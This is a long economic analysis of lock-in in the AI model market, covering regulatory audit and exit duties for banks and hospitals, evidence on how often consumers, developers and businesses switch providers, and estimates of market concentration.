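For businesses that build on an API, memory is unlikely to be the strongest tie, because they usually store it in their own databases. The travel company could connect the same customer records to a rival's model, though moving its harness would take more work. For individuals and for teams with embedded agents, memory could well be the biggest obstacle to leaving, but nobody has measured it against the others. Brcic suggests comparing how long people stay with and without memory, and how long they take to work equally well on a new platform. Long retention alone would not show that memory was the reason people stayed, since the subscribers Einav and colleagues studied also kept paying for newspapers, which have no such memory.

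## Do audit records and approvals tie regulated firms to one provider?

The travel company can change models once its own tests look good enough, but a bank, hospital or public agency may also have to convince a supervisor, an auditor or a court. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage and they complain two years later, the bank has to show what its system did with the application and how staff had checked that the system was fit for the job. The bank's evidence is its audit record, much of which concerns one particular model.

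A European bank might build an assistant on a frontier model for its mortgage staff. The assistant would read an applicant's payslips, tax returns and bank statements, work out their income and regular spending, and rate how easily they could afford the loan. A loan officer would then decide whether to approve it.

### Approving the first model

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. It exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, so an assistant that only copied figures from payslips into a form might avoid these duties. But this one also rates affordability, and under draft guidelines from May 2026, one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk, according to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry.

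Because the bank built the assistant, the bank has to test it, document it and assess whether it complies. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that credit systems need no outside assessor, so approval mostly takes the bank's own staff time.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

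Once the duties apply, the bank will have to keep the assistant's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. The Act sets this minimum both for organisations that use a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 26*) and for those that build one (Article 19, as published by activeMind.legal). Banks have to keep the logs with the records financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

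The bank's contract with the model's developer falls under another law, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, every contract for a digital service must require the supplier to return the bank's data in an easily accessible format when the contract ends. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a tested exit plan, and the contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

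American banks face less specific rules. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that had applied since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. The guidance is also not enforceable. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under their general duties. The regulators' guidance on suppliers covers the relationship from planning to termination, according to the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group.

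In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles have applied to larger banks since May 2024. Their definition of a model includes systems with written inputs and outputs, so the loan assistant would probably count as one.

The table compares these rules with those for medical devices in the EU.

| Rules | Does a new model need fresh checks? | Who keeps the records, and in what format? | How long after the contract ends? |
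|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Yes, if the change is substantial | Builder and user each keep the logs they control, in no set format | No separate period; logs last at least six months |
| DORA | Not covered, but exit plans need testing | Supplier returns the bank's data in an accessible format | No period set |
| US model-risk guidance | Generative AI is outside its scope | Not covered for generative AI | Not covered |
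| UK model-risk principles | Expected after a material change | Bank documents its models, in no set format | No period set |
| EU medical devices | Yes, if safety or performance could change | Manufacturer keeps the technical file | Ten years after the last device is sold, or 15 for implants |

### Replacing the model

If the developer retires the bank's model after the Act's high-risk duties have begun, the bank may have to repeat its conformity assessment, the documented check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. It must do so if the replacement is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. A new model could well qualify, since it may make different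 errors when reading documents or rate some groups of applicants differently.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European research centre CERRE, discusses a similar case in which a vendor replaces the model in a recruitment system with a newer version. Whether the change is substantial depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated. Even a full reassessment need not repeat tests of parts that the change doesn't affect. The bank would have to retest accuracy and fairness, but probably not the controls on which staff can open a file. Microsoft was among the companies that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

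The legal test is the same whether the new model comes from the current provider or a rival, so again only the extra work of moving to a rival ties the bank to its provider. Suppose testing the assistant and updating its documents takes 45 staff-days, and checking a new supplier's security and contract takes another 15. Both moves require the 45 days, so leaving adds only 15, for a net cost of $15,000 at $1,000 per staff-day.

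If the original assessment anticipated newer versions of the same model and fixed the tests each must pass, the successor might need only 15 days. The rival would still need 60, so the net cost of leaving would triple to $45,000. If the assessment instead allowed any developer's model that passed the same tests, a rival would need about 30 days and the net cost would fall back to $15,000. The bank can therefore create or avoid much of its own lock-in when it writes the first assessment.

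It is unclear how broadly the bank could write it. CERRE notes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and a promise to use "any suitable model" may be too vague to count as foreseeing a change. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

Time may matter more than staff costs. If the bank needs four months to validate a replacement, Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days before retiring a model is too short, and the bank may not have the staff to examine two candidates at once. A regulated firm in a hurry is therefore more likely to take the successor from the supplier it has already checked than to compare rivals.

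The AI Act also gives firms a reason not to change older systems. High-risk systems already in use when the new duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a new model counts as such a change, a bank that launches its assistant in 2026 could switch providers in November 2027 and keep the exemption, but would lose it by switching in January 2028. Staying with the same provider would protect the exemption only until that provider retired the model. A bank running an open-weight model on its own computers could keep the exemption for years, so the rule may favour open-weight models over frontier providers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

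Hospitals usually buy AI as part of a finished medical device, so the device's manufacturer handles a change of model. The manufacturer can reduce the work by submitting a plan that lists future changes and the tests each one must pass. American law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve such plans since 2022. A plan for retraining the same model on newer patients is easier to write than one for replacing it with another developer's model, so these plans may favour the existing supplier.

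In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and an update changes the scores. The manufacturer's plan included the change, so it probably needs no new assessment. But two other vendors' systems use the same scores, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Those systems may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested, and the ward system could perform worse although nobody has changed it. Similarly, the bank may have to recheck any ordinary credit-scoring model that relies on the assistant's income figures.

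### What happens to the old evidence

Even after the new model passes its tests, the bank may no longer be able to compare this year's decisions with last year's. If the old model rated 70 per cent of applicants as comfortably able to afford their loans and the new one rates 64 per cent that way, the cause could be the model or a change in who is applying. The bank can find out by running the new model on last year's applications, if it has kept the documents and privacy law allows it to use them.

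This also helps with validation. Suppose the two models give different incomes for 60 of 2,000 old applications, and staff find that the new model was right in 35 and the old one in 25. If the models were equally good, the standard error of the gap would be √60, or about 7.7 applications, so chance could easily explain the gap of ten. Staff would also need to check a sample of the applications on which the models agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

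The bank would face the same problem with the successor, though probably less so if the developer trained it similarly. In both cases the bank cannot count on rerunning a retired model to explain an old decision, so it has to save the documents, the prompt, the model's name and version, the answer and the loan officer's decision at the time of the decision. A bank that does this loses little evidence by changing provider.

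A bank that switches providers can still lose evidence that only the old provider holds, such as test results and activity logs on its platform. Customers who stay can lose such evidence too, as with OpenAI's hosted tests. Other evidence, including the model's full reasoning, never reaches the customer. If the assistant misjudged someone's income, the bank can show the documents and the answer, but perhaps not why the model went wrong.

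The EU's July 2026 changes to the AI Act may help. They require a model's supplier and the builder of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply, and a supplier that breaks this duty can be fined. A bank could ask for access to continue after the contract ends, though the Act does not specifically require this. The rule also covers general-purpose models under open-source licences. This may be awkward for a bank that downloads an open-weight model, because it may have no contract with the developer.

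There is little public evidence on what this costs. Banks rarely publish their validation budgets, and CERRE gives no figures. Audit records plausibly discourage regulated firms from leaving a provider, but the evidence is weak.

### Do exit plans cancel the effect?

Some of these rules are meant to make leaving easier. Under DORA, a bank has to identify alternatives for its critical services and plan how to move the data securely to another supplier or bring the work in-house. Before signing, it has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier for other critical services. It also needs the right to terminate in certain circumstances, including a material change in the service, which might cover the retirement of a model. Since 2022, banks in the UK have had to plan their exit from important outsourcing deals.

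If the bank takes its plan seriously, it does some of the work of switching in advance. For example, it could run a rival's model on 300 old applications each year and keep the results, so it would already know how well the model performs and which documents the model misreads. If the bank had also checked the rival's security and agreed terms, most of the 15 extra days in the earlier example would disappear.

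DORA requires exit plans only for services that support critical or important functions. If loan officers could go back to reading payslips themselves, a bank might reasonably decide that the AI assistant doing this work doesn't support such a function. An exit plan also doesn't have to name another frontier model, since the bank can do the work in-house instead. A plan to return to manual work may satisfy the rule without making it any easier to buy from a rival.

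FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, a trade-press article, notes that the law sets no single deadline for completing an exit. It argues that legal teams often finish their part well ahead of schedule, while operations teams face an unrealistic migration timetable. The article gives no data for this, but a contract is easier to prepare than a working replacement.

DORA also makes it more expensive for a bank to add a supplier. The bank has to investigate each new one, enter the contract in a register and, for critical services, tell its supervisor about the plan. These steps are reasonable, but they favour suppliers the bank has already approved and make it more expensive to use several at once.

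Buying models through a cloud company may make it easier for a bank to switch models, because it may be able to do so under a contract it has already checked. The rules could therefore strengthen banks' ties to their cloud companies. The bank would still have to test the new model and consider the developer's role as a subcontractor.

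## How often do customers actually switch?

The travel company's engineer-days and the bank's staff-days are estimates of the work needed to leave a provider. Payment and usage records show how often customers leave, but they are hard to interpret because a customer who stays may be locked in or may prefer the product.

### Why customers stay

Payment records can show that a customer stayed with a provider without showing why. Suppose one company gains $40,000 a year from provider A, after paying for it, and would gain $30,000 from provider B. It would stay even if switching were free. A second company gains $30,000 from A and would gain $40,000 from B, but switching would cost $30,000, so it also stays if it plans only a year ahead. A third may never have compared the two, like many of the subscribers Einav and colleagues studied, who cancelled only when a new card forced them to decide.

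Researchers learn more when B's offer improves but the cost of moving to it doesn't change, as when B releases a better model. If a tenth of A's customers leave in the month after the release, those customers expected to gain more than the cost of switching. If nobody leaves, either the cost is high or the new model isn't much better for the work A's customers do.

Comparing new customers with existing ones also helps show why customers stay. If 40 of every 100 new customers choose provider A, while 90 of every 100 of A's existing customers renew, then switching costs and inattention explain at most about 50 of the 90 renewals. The true number is probably lower, since existing customers chose A partly because it suited them.

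### Consumers

The largest study of paying consumers is *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses anonymised American card payments from January 2021 to April 2026. The data came from the payments company Fiserv and covered 174 million people. The researchers kept only months with at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely that they were seeing each person's main card, and this left 82 million people (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

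In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of these consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the developer of Grok. OpenAI had the most subscribers, at 2.4 per cent, against 0.5 per cent for Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. The Bank of America Institute found a similar share in its own payments data, where about 3 per cent of the bank's households paid for AI and spent a median of $20 a month.

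After a year, about 45 per cent of OpenAI's subscribers were still paying, compared with 33 per cent of xAI's, 30 per cent of Anthropic's and 25 per cent of Google's, according to a Chinese news report on a Harvard study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). The study's own summary puts the lowest figure at 20 per cent. Netflix and Spotify each kept nearly 70 per cent of their subscribers.

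Many subscribers who leave do so in the first month. OpenAI lost 23 of every 100 new subscribers within a month and 55 within a year, so after the first month it lost only about 5 per cent of the remaining subscribers each month. A service that keeps 70 per cent of its subscribers over a year loses about 3 per cent a month on average. People who pay for one month to try a product explain a good part of the gap in retention between ChatGPT and Netflix.

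A ChatGPT subscriber who cancels may have switched to Claude or Gemini, but may equally have gone back to the free version or stopped using AI. Someone who returns to the free version keeps their account and may keep its memory, so they could be easy to win back.

The first of Egan and colleagues' three pieces of evidence that many people see the services as interchangeable is that switching rises around major releases. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it from another provider or renewed rose by about 25 per cent that month and 23 per cent the next. A 25 per cent rise would take a share of 4 per cent to 5 per cent, for example. The measure counts renewals as well as switches, so the effect on switching alone could be larger or smaller.

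Second, fewer people now pay for several services at once, although the practice is still common. When one assistant wrote better and another handled images better, keen users had a reason to pay for both. As each provider added what the others had, a second subscription became less useful. Egan and colleagues take the decline as a sign of weak differentiation. The decline may also have made switching slightly harder, because people who pay for two assistants already know how to use the alternative.

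Third, they estimated a model of what people choose to buy. Someone may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general, or because each makes the other more useful. These explanations have different implications for competition, and following the same people over time helped the researchers separate them. They found that preferences for particular providers were weak compared with the preference for AI as a whole. The correlation between people's preferences for OpenAI and for Anthropic was 0.89, so about four-fifths of the variation in one is shared with the other.

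The same model gives a price elasticity of about −4.6, so a provider that raised its price by 1 per cent, or 20 cents on a $20 plan, would lose roughly 4.6 per cent of its paying users. The main consumer plans have mostly stayed at about $20 since they began, so few subscribers have faced a price rise, and the estimate probably depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. Some of the people who would cancel would also move to the provider's own free version without switching providers.

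Vincent Yao, one of the four researchers, is a paid consultant to Fiserv, and he and Mark Egan both sit on its advisory council without pay. Fiserv sells payment services, so it has no obvious stake in whether AI subscribers are loyal. The limits of the data matter more. The data exclude free users and company accounts, and people who move a subscription to a card outside the sample or start paying through an app store may look like they cancelled. These gaps make people seem quicker to leave than they are.

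Other payment data show much higher retention. Earnest Analytics' undated *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* found that 89 per cent of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying after one quarter and 74 per cent after three. The rates in Egan and colleagues' study imply about 70 and 52 per cent. Earnest may have followed an earlier and more enthusiastic group of subscribers. Counting by quarter may also hide short gaps in payment, since a customer who pays once in three months could count as retained.

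YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, followed 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later 80.4 per cent were still paying. Much of the difference from Egan and colleagues' figures arises because they followed people from their first payment, while YipitData took everyone who was subscribed on one day, a method that overrepresents long-standing subscribers.

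For example, if 100 people subscribe every month, and 50 leave after one month while 50 stay for two years, half of each group of new subscribers remain after six months. On a given day, however, the service has 50 short-stay subscribers and 1,200 long-stay ones, and 900 of those 1,250 people, or 72 per cent, will still be there six months later. The two rates differ even though subscribers behave the same way in both cases. YipitData's 80.4 per cent equals a loss of about 3.6 per cent a month, fairly close to the 5 per cent a month that OpenAI lost after the first month in the card data.

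YipitData also followed 2,439 people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. After six months, 24.7 per cent paid only for Claude and 5 per cent only for ChatGPT, while about two-thirds still paid for both. These people had already overcome any difficulty in using a second assistant, so either one was probably easy to drop. Many more stopped paying for ChatGPT than for Claude, which suggests that preference drove the choice. YipitData warns that it may miss some direct ChatGPT cancellations, which would make the gap larger.

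Not knowing about the alternatives probably doesn't stop many people from switching. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey in which 98.9 per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 95.8 per cent had heard of Gemini. Claude was in a group of assistants that 77 to 79 per cent had heard of.

These figures make it hard to argue that most consumer subscribers are locked in during their first year. They are less informative about people who have paid for two years and built up a long history with one assistant. Such subscribers leave at a low rate, and card payments cannot show whether they stay because of the assistant's memory of them, habit or satisfaction.

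### Developers

The best evidence on how often developers switch comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models. Its records track usage rather than subscriptions, so they can show customers moving work between models from week to week.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They worked at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in it. They grouped users by the month they first used a model and counted how many were active on it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The groups that kept the most users, including people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, still had about 40 per cent of their members in the fifth month.

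Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. In their account, a new model is sometimes the first that can do a particular job. Developers who need that job done build their systems around the model and then have little reason to switch. They describe this as strong lock-in. But the retention figures would look the same if these developers stayed because the model was still the best for the job, and the researchers could not check this because they had no access to the text of the requests.

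Their measure also tracks retention by model rather than by provider. A developer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor, released in September 2025, counts as lost even though they stayed with Anthropic. Loyalty to the provider was therefore probably higher than 40 per cent in that group. In some groups of DeepSeek users, retention fell and then rose again, which the researchers attribute to users trying alternatives and finding DeepSeek better. People who leave and return within a few months can't face high switching costs in either direction.

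#### Shares that fall while usage grows

Closed models averaged 70 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens over the year. The share of open-weight models grew from a small base to about a third by late 2025. Taboga finds that use of open-weight models rose sharply in the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, but that use of closed models also kept growing.

A falling share therefore doesn't show that customers left. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew about 110-fold over those eighteen months. If the closed models' share had dropped from 85 to 50 per cent in that time, their traffic would still have grown more than sixtyfold. New work could account for the whole change, without any existing application switching.

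In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and followed each model version from the fourth week after its launch. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and had about 4 per cent of that share left after a year. Its price hardly changed, so customers were responding to better alternatives.

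Versions lose share partly because the market grows. Over a typical version's first year, total spending on the platform rose about twelvefold, while the revenue of the median version still on sale fell by only 8 per cent. A version that earned $1 million a week in a market of $10 million a week would earn $920,000 in a $120 million market a year later, so its share would fall from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues found that versions also lose share within the individual applications that use them. Developers were therefore moving a growing part of each application's work to newer models, even if they didn't abandon the old one.

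Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third. The range depends on how readily customers treat two models from the same developer as substitutes, which Zhang and colleagues had to assume or estimate. The rivals' portion falls to about two-thirds under a different definition of a frontier model. Individual cases vary widely. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80 per cent of paid revenue. Anthropic released its successor in late February, and a month later the older model had about a quarter of its former share. Most of the business it lost probably stayed with Anthropic.

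How fast customers switch also depends on the task. A frontier model's share of programming work halved in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play took about seven months. Its share of translation didn't decline over the first year, apparently because customers were still adopting each model during most of it. Programmers may switch so fast partly because they can usually run their tests on a new model and quickly see whether it does better.

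These developers respond to quality much more than to price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model's share increases about fifteenfold when its capability improves by one standard deviation, measured across the models on sale. A 10 per cent price rise reduces the typical model's share by only about 7 per cent. This estimate of the price effect may be too low, because expensive models often have advantages that benchmarks miss. Even so, a provider that falls behind on quality can expect to lose these customers within months, whatever discount it offers.

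#### Why OpenRouter overstates switching

Many of OpenRouter's customers chose the service because it makes changing models easy. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the most sensitive buyers in the market, say big companies with negotiated contracts are absent, and expect companies with tested, approved integrations to switch more slowly.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that 70 per cent of OpenRouter accounts had used at least two providers and that the average account had used more than five models. Their data run from January 2024 to April 2026, so an account that sent one request to Gemini in 2024 and thousands to Claude since then could count as using two providers, even though trying a second model takes much less work than depending on it.

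Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's tokens. If half of its traffic changed provider each year and a tenth of all other traffic did, the figure for the whole market would be about 11 per cent. OpenRouter's records show what happens when switching is technically very easy, so they are a poor guide to how often a hospital or a bank changes provider.

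### Businesses

Researchers have published payment records for consumers but not for large companies, so the evidence on large companies comes from surveys and individual cases. In the summer of 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. Over the previous year, 11 per cent had moved to another provider, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 per cent had not changed models.

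About 86 per cent of the companies that changed models stayed with their provider. This is close to the 84 per cent of federal offices that stayed with Honeywell when they bought another mainframe, but far from the pattern on OpenRouter. The comparison is rough, because Menlo counted companies while Zhang and colleagues measured shares of spending in a growing market. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic, which was gaining business customers at the time.

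These figures fit a net switching cost, since upgrading to a provider's new model usually takes less work than moving to a rival. But companies would have upgraded even with no switching cost if the new model was about as good as rivals' models for their work, or better, and this explanation is simpler. A survey could separate the two by asking companies which model they would pick if they were starting again and comparing the answers with what they use.

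Surveys of multi-homing give a very different impression. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and published the results in early 2026. It found that 81 per cent used three or more model families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. The 81 per cent includes companies that were only testing some of those models, though people often cite such figures as evidence that companies can switch freely.

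Even in production, using three families doesn't mean that any of them could replace another. A company might use Claude for writing software, GPT for customer service and Gemini inside its office suite. The company would be multi-homing, but each application would depend on one provider. Replacing GPT in customer service with Claude or Gemini would still mean rewriting the prompts and testing the harness again. But the company would save the time needed to approve a new supplier, which for a bank could be the larger part of the net switching cost.

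#### Full migrations

Taboga reports that Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek, the clearest known case of a company leaving a frontier provider entirely. Lindy sells AI assistants for work such as email and scheduling, so it pays for a model every time a customer uses its product, and the model is probably one of its main costs. If the move had taken ten engineers three months, or about 600 working days, it would have cost $600,000 at $1,000 a day. A saving of $3 million a year would have repaid that in less than three months.

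Few companies have reasons to switch as strong as Lindy's. Its engineers already specialized in running agents, and it could presumably change models without the approvals a bank would need. Moving to an open-weight model also made the next move easier, because several companies can host the same model and a customer can change hosts without changing the model's behavior.

Cases like this also reach the public selectively, because a company that cut its bill by millions has reason to publicize it, while one that tested a rival for two months and gave up usually says nothing. Lindy's move shows that a company can replace a frontier provider across a whole product when the saving is large enough, but not how many others have tried.

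Business software companies generally retain customers well. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites a survey in which the median company selling software subscriptions to businesses kept 91 per cent of its existing revenue in 2025. Lisa acknowledges that this figure isn't directly comparable with the consumer figures, because it measures revenue rather than customers. If AI providers report similar numbers, those alone won't show that their customers are locked in. That would also require evidence that many of them had turned down a better offer.

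### The measures compared

The table lists the main measures for each group of customers and the direction in which each probably misleads.

| Segment | Measure | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | New subscribers still paying after a year (Egan and colleagues) | 20–45%, depending on provider | Overstates leaving, since it misses some payment methods and continued free use |
| Consumers | ChatGPT subscribers still paying after three quarters (Earnest Analytics) | 74% | May overstate loyalty, if quarterly counts hide gaps |
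| Consumers | Existing ChatGPT-only subscribers still paying after six months (YipitData) | 80% | Overstates loyalty, since long-standing subscribers dominate and some cancellations are missing |
| Developers | Users still active on the same model in the fifth month (Aubakirova and colleagues) | About 40% in the best groups | Understates loyalty to the provider, since upgrades count as leaving, but covers only the best groups |
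| Developers | Accounts that have used two or more providers (Borri and colleagues) | 70% | Overstates multi-homing, since brief trials count |
| Developers | Time for a frontier version to lose half its revenue share (Zhang and colleagues) | 12 weeks | Overstates switching, since the market is growing and its buyers can move easily |
| Businesses | Changed provider in the past year (Menlo Ventures) | 11% | Uncertain, since the sample is small and the surveyor has a stake in Anthropic |
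| Businesses | Use three or more model families (Andreessen Horowitz) | 81% | Overstates the ability to switch, since it includes testing and separate uses |
| Businesses | Reported full migrations, such as Lindy's | A few cases | Overstates switching, since successful moves get more publicity |

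## How concentrated is the market, and is lock-in the cause?

Most companies that change models stay with the same provider, but Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in some measures of sales to businesses since 2023. This can happen if most of the money is new each year, because a challenger can then pass the leader without taking its customers. Knowing how much of the market the leading developers hold would help show whether lock-in protects them, but estimates of market concentration (HHI) for 2026 differ by a factor of two.

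### What each figure measures

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that the HHI for access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent over those three years. Du had no records of transactions and estimated the shares from proxies. At least one estimate, DeepSeek's, looks high for a measure of sales. Du estimated that its share rose from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months, but it was only 1 per cent of the business market in mid-2025 according to *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a Menlo Ventures press release published by National Law Review.

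Du calls the early 2026 market "moderately concentrated", using thresholds that the American authorities adopted in 2010, when a market counted as highly concentrated only above 2,500. The 2023 merger guidelines returned to an older threshold of 1,800, which the U.S. Department of Justice traces to 1982. The FTC, which also enforces competition law, has since confirmed that the 2023 guidelines are in effect. Under these guidelines, the market Du describes was highly concentrated throughout, including at 2,086. The thresholds help authorities decide which mergers to examine closely, and it is not illegal for a firm to sell in a market above them.

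Menlo's own figures show concentration rising. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), its latest yearly report on enterprise AI, measures shares of what businesses spend on model APIs, so it leaves out per-seat subscriptions. In 2025 Anthropic had 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21, which gives

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The other 12 per cent would add 144 to the HHI if a single firm had all of it, and less otherwise. In 2026 the three shares were 55, 31 and 9 per cent, so the HHI was at least 4,067.

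Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the web page with these figures congratulates Anthropic on its IPO. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, and its survey report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. The executives surveyed expected OpenAI to take 53 per cent in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Those expected shares imply an HHI of at least 3,457.

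The two investors may disagree about who leads because they surveyed different customers. a16z surveyed only companies with revenue of at least $500 million, while Menlo's mid-2025 figures also covered successful AI start-ups, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Start-ups that sell coding tools buy a great deal of model access, and many of them built on Claude. Both sets of figures are still far above 1,800.

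Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts customers instead of dollars. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 56.8 per cent paid for some kind of AI. The first two figures add up to 85.4, so at least 28.6 per cent of businesses paid both, or half of those that paid for AI. Because the groups overlap, squaring these percentages would not give an HHI. Adoption is also a poor guide to revenue, since 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what the two companies earn from Ramp's customers. Ramp probably misses some use too, because a company that buys Claude through Amazon or gets Gemini with Google Workspace may make no separate payment for it.

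The OECD counted 47 language-model developers in April 2026. The count is a useful measure of entry, but it gives a firm with no customers the same weight as OpenAI. The OECD also says that a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months, and that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

| Source | What it measures | Latest figures | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Access to language models, estimated from proxies | OpenAI 34%, DeepSeek 13% | 2,086 |
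| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on model APIs | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | At least 4,067 |
| a16z | Large companies' spending on models, as executives expected it for 2026 | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | At least 3,457 |
| Kharazian | Businesses in Ramp's data that pay each provider | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | None, since customers overlap |
| OECD | Number of developers | 47, of which 8 offer the best performance at their price | None |

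The consumer market is separate and has a different leader, OpenAI. In Egan and colleagues' card data, nearly five times as many Americans paid OpenAI as paid Anthropic in April 2026.

Even the size of the business market is uncertain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates of the 2025 market that range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, depending on what they include. A firm with $20 billion of sales would have 54 per cent of the smallest total and just over 1 per cent of the largest. Market shares are also sometimes applied to the wrong total. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) applies Menlo Ventures' 2025 API shares to the whole $37 billion, although Menlo Ventures (2025) reports that more than half of that money went to applications.

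### Other reasons for a market with few sellers

High fixed costs can limit the number of developers even when customers can leave at any time. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $15 billion a year. Then at most four developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles, at most two can.

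According to Brookings, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has attributed the small number of sellers to the cost of developing models. Brookings adds that even Apple chose to use Google's models instead of paying to develop its own. Menlo Ventures estimates that the industry earns $1.70 for each dollar it spends developing models. That leaves 70 cents for running the models, selling them and everything else, so there may not be room for many more developers at current spending. Getting close to the frontier can cost much less. Du puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, against $340 million for GPT-4.5, though the DeepSeek figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research.

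Access to computing power may reinforce an early lead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for AI chips in 2023, according to the OECD, so developers also compete for one company's output. But computing power alone doesn't explain the shares. Google designs its own AI chips and runs one of the three largest clouds, yet its share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent in Menlo's figures.

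Cloud partnerships affect which models a company can easily buy. OpenAI lost share for most of the three years in which Microsoft had exclusive rights to resell its models, and it regained four points in the year the exclusivity ended. The deal may have held it back, but the gain is small and OpenAI also released better models that year. Marciniak points out that models from different developers may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. The HHI for models would not measure that dependence. In 2023 the three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of the worldwide cloud market.

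Established companies benefit from selling AI through products their customers already use. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?*, a trade blog's account of a 2026 survey, attributes Gemini's growth among businesses to accounts Google already had. Menlo Ventures finds that established software companies receive 91 per cent of spending on AI applications for IT departments and 68 per cent for human resources, but only 4 per cent for coding. Those companies' systems already hold their customers' IT and personnel records, so lock-in that predates AI probably explains part of the difference.

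The OECD lists switching costs as a feature of the chip, cloud and application markets, but not of the model market. For models, it lists fixed costs, economies of scale, reputation and the advantages of having more data. This judgment can be tested against what happened when better models appeared.

### Has lock-in protected the leaders?

OpenAI lost its early lead in the business market, which suggests that lock-in is not the main reason for the leaders' position. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50 per cent in 2023, 34 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 24 and then 32 per cent. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's finding that some companies had switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Companies that changed models most often cited security and safety (46 per cent), price (44 per cent) and performance (42 per cent)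 as their reasons.

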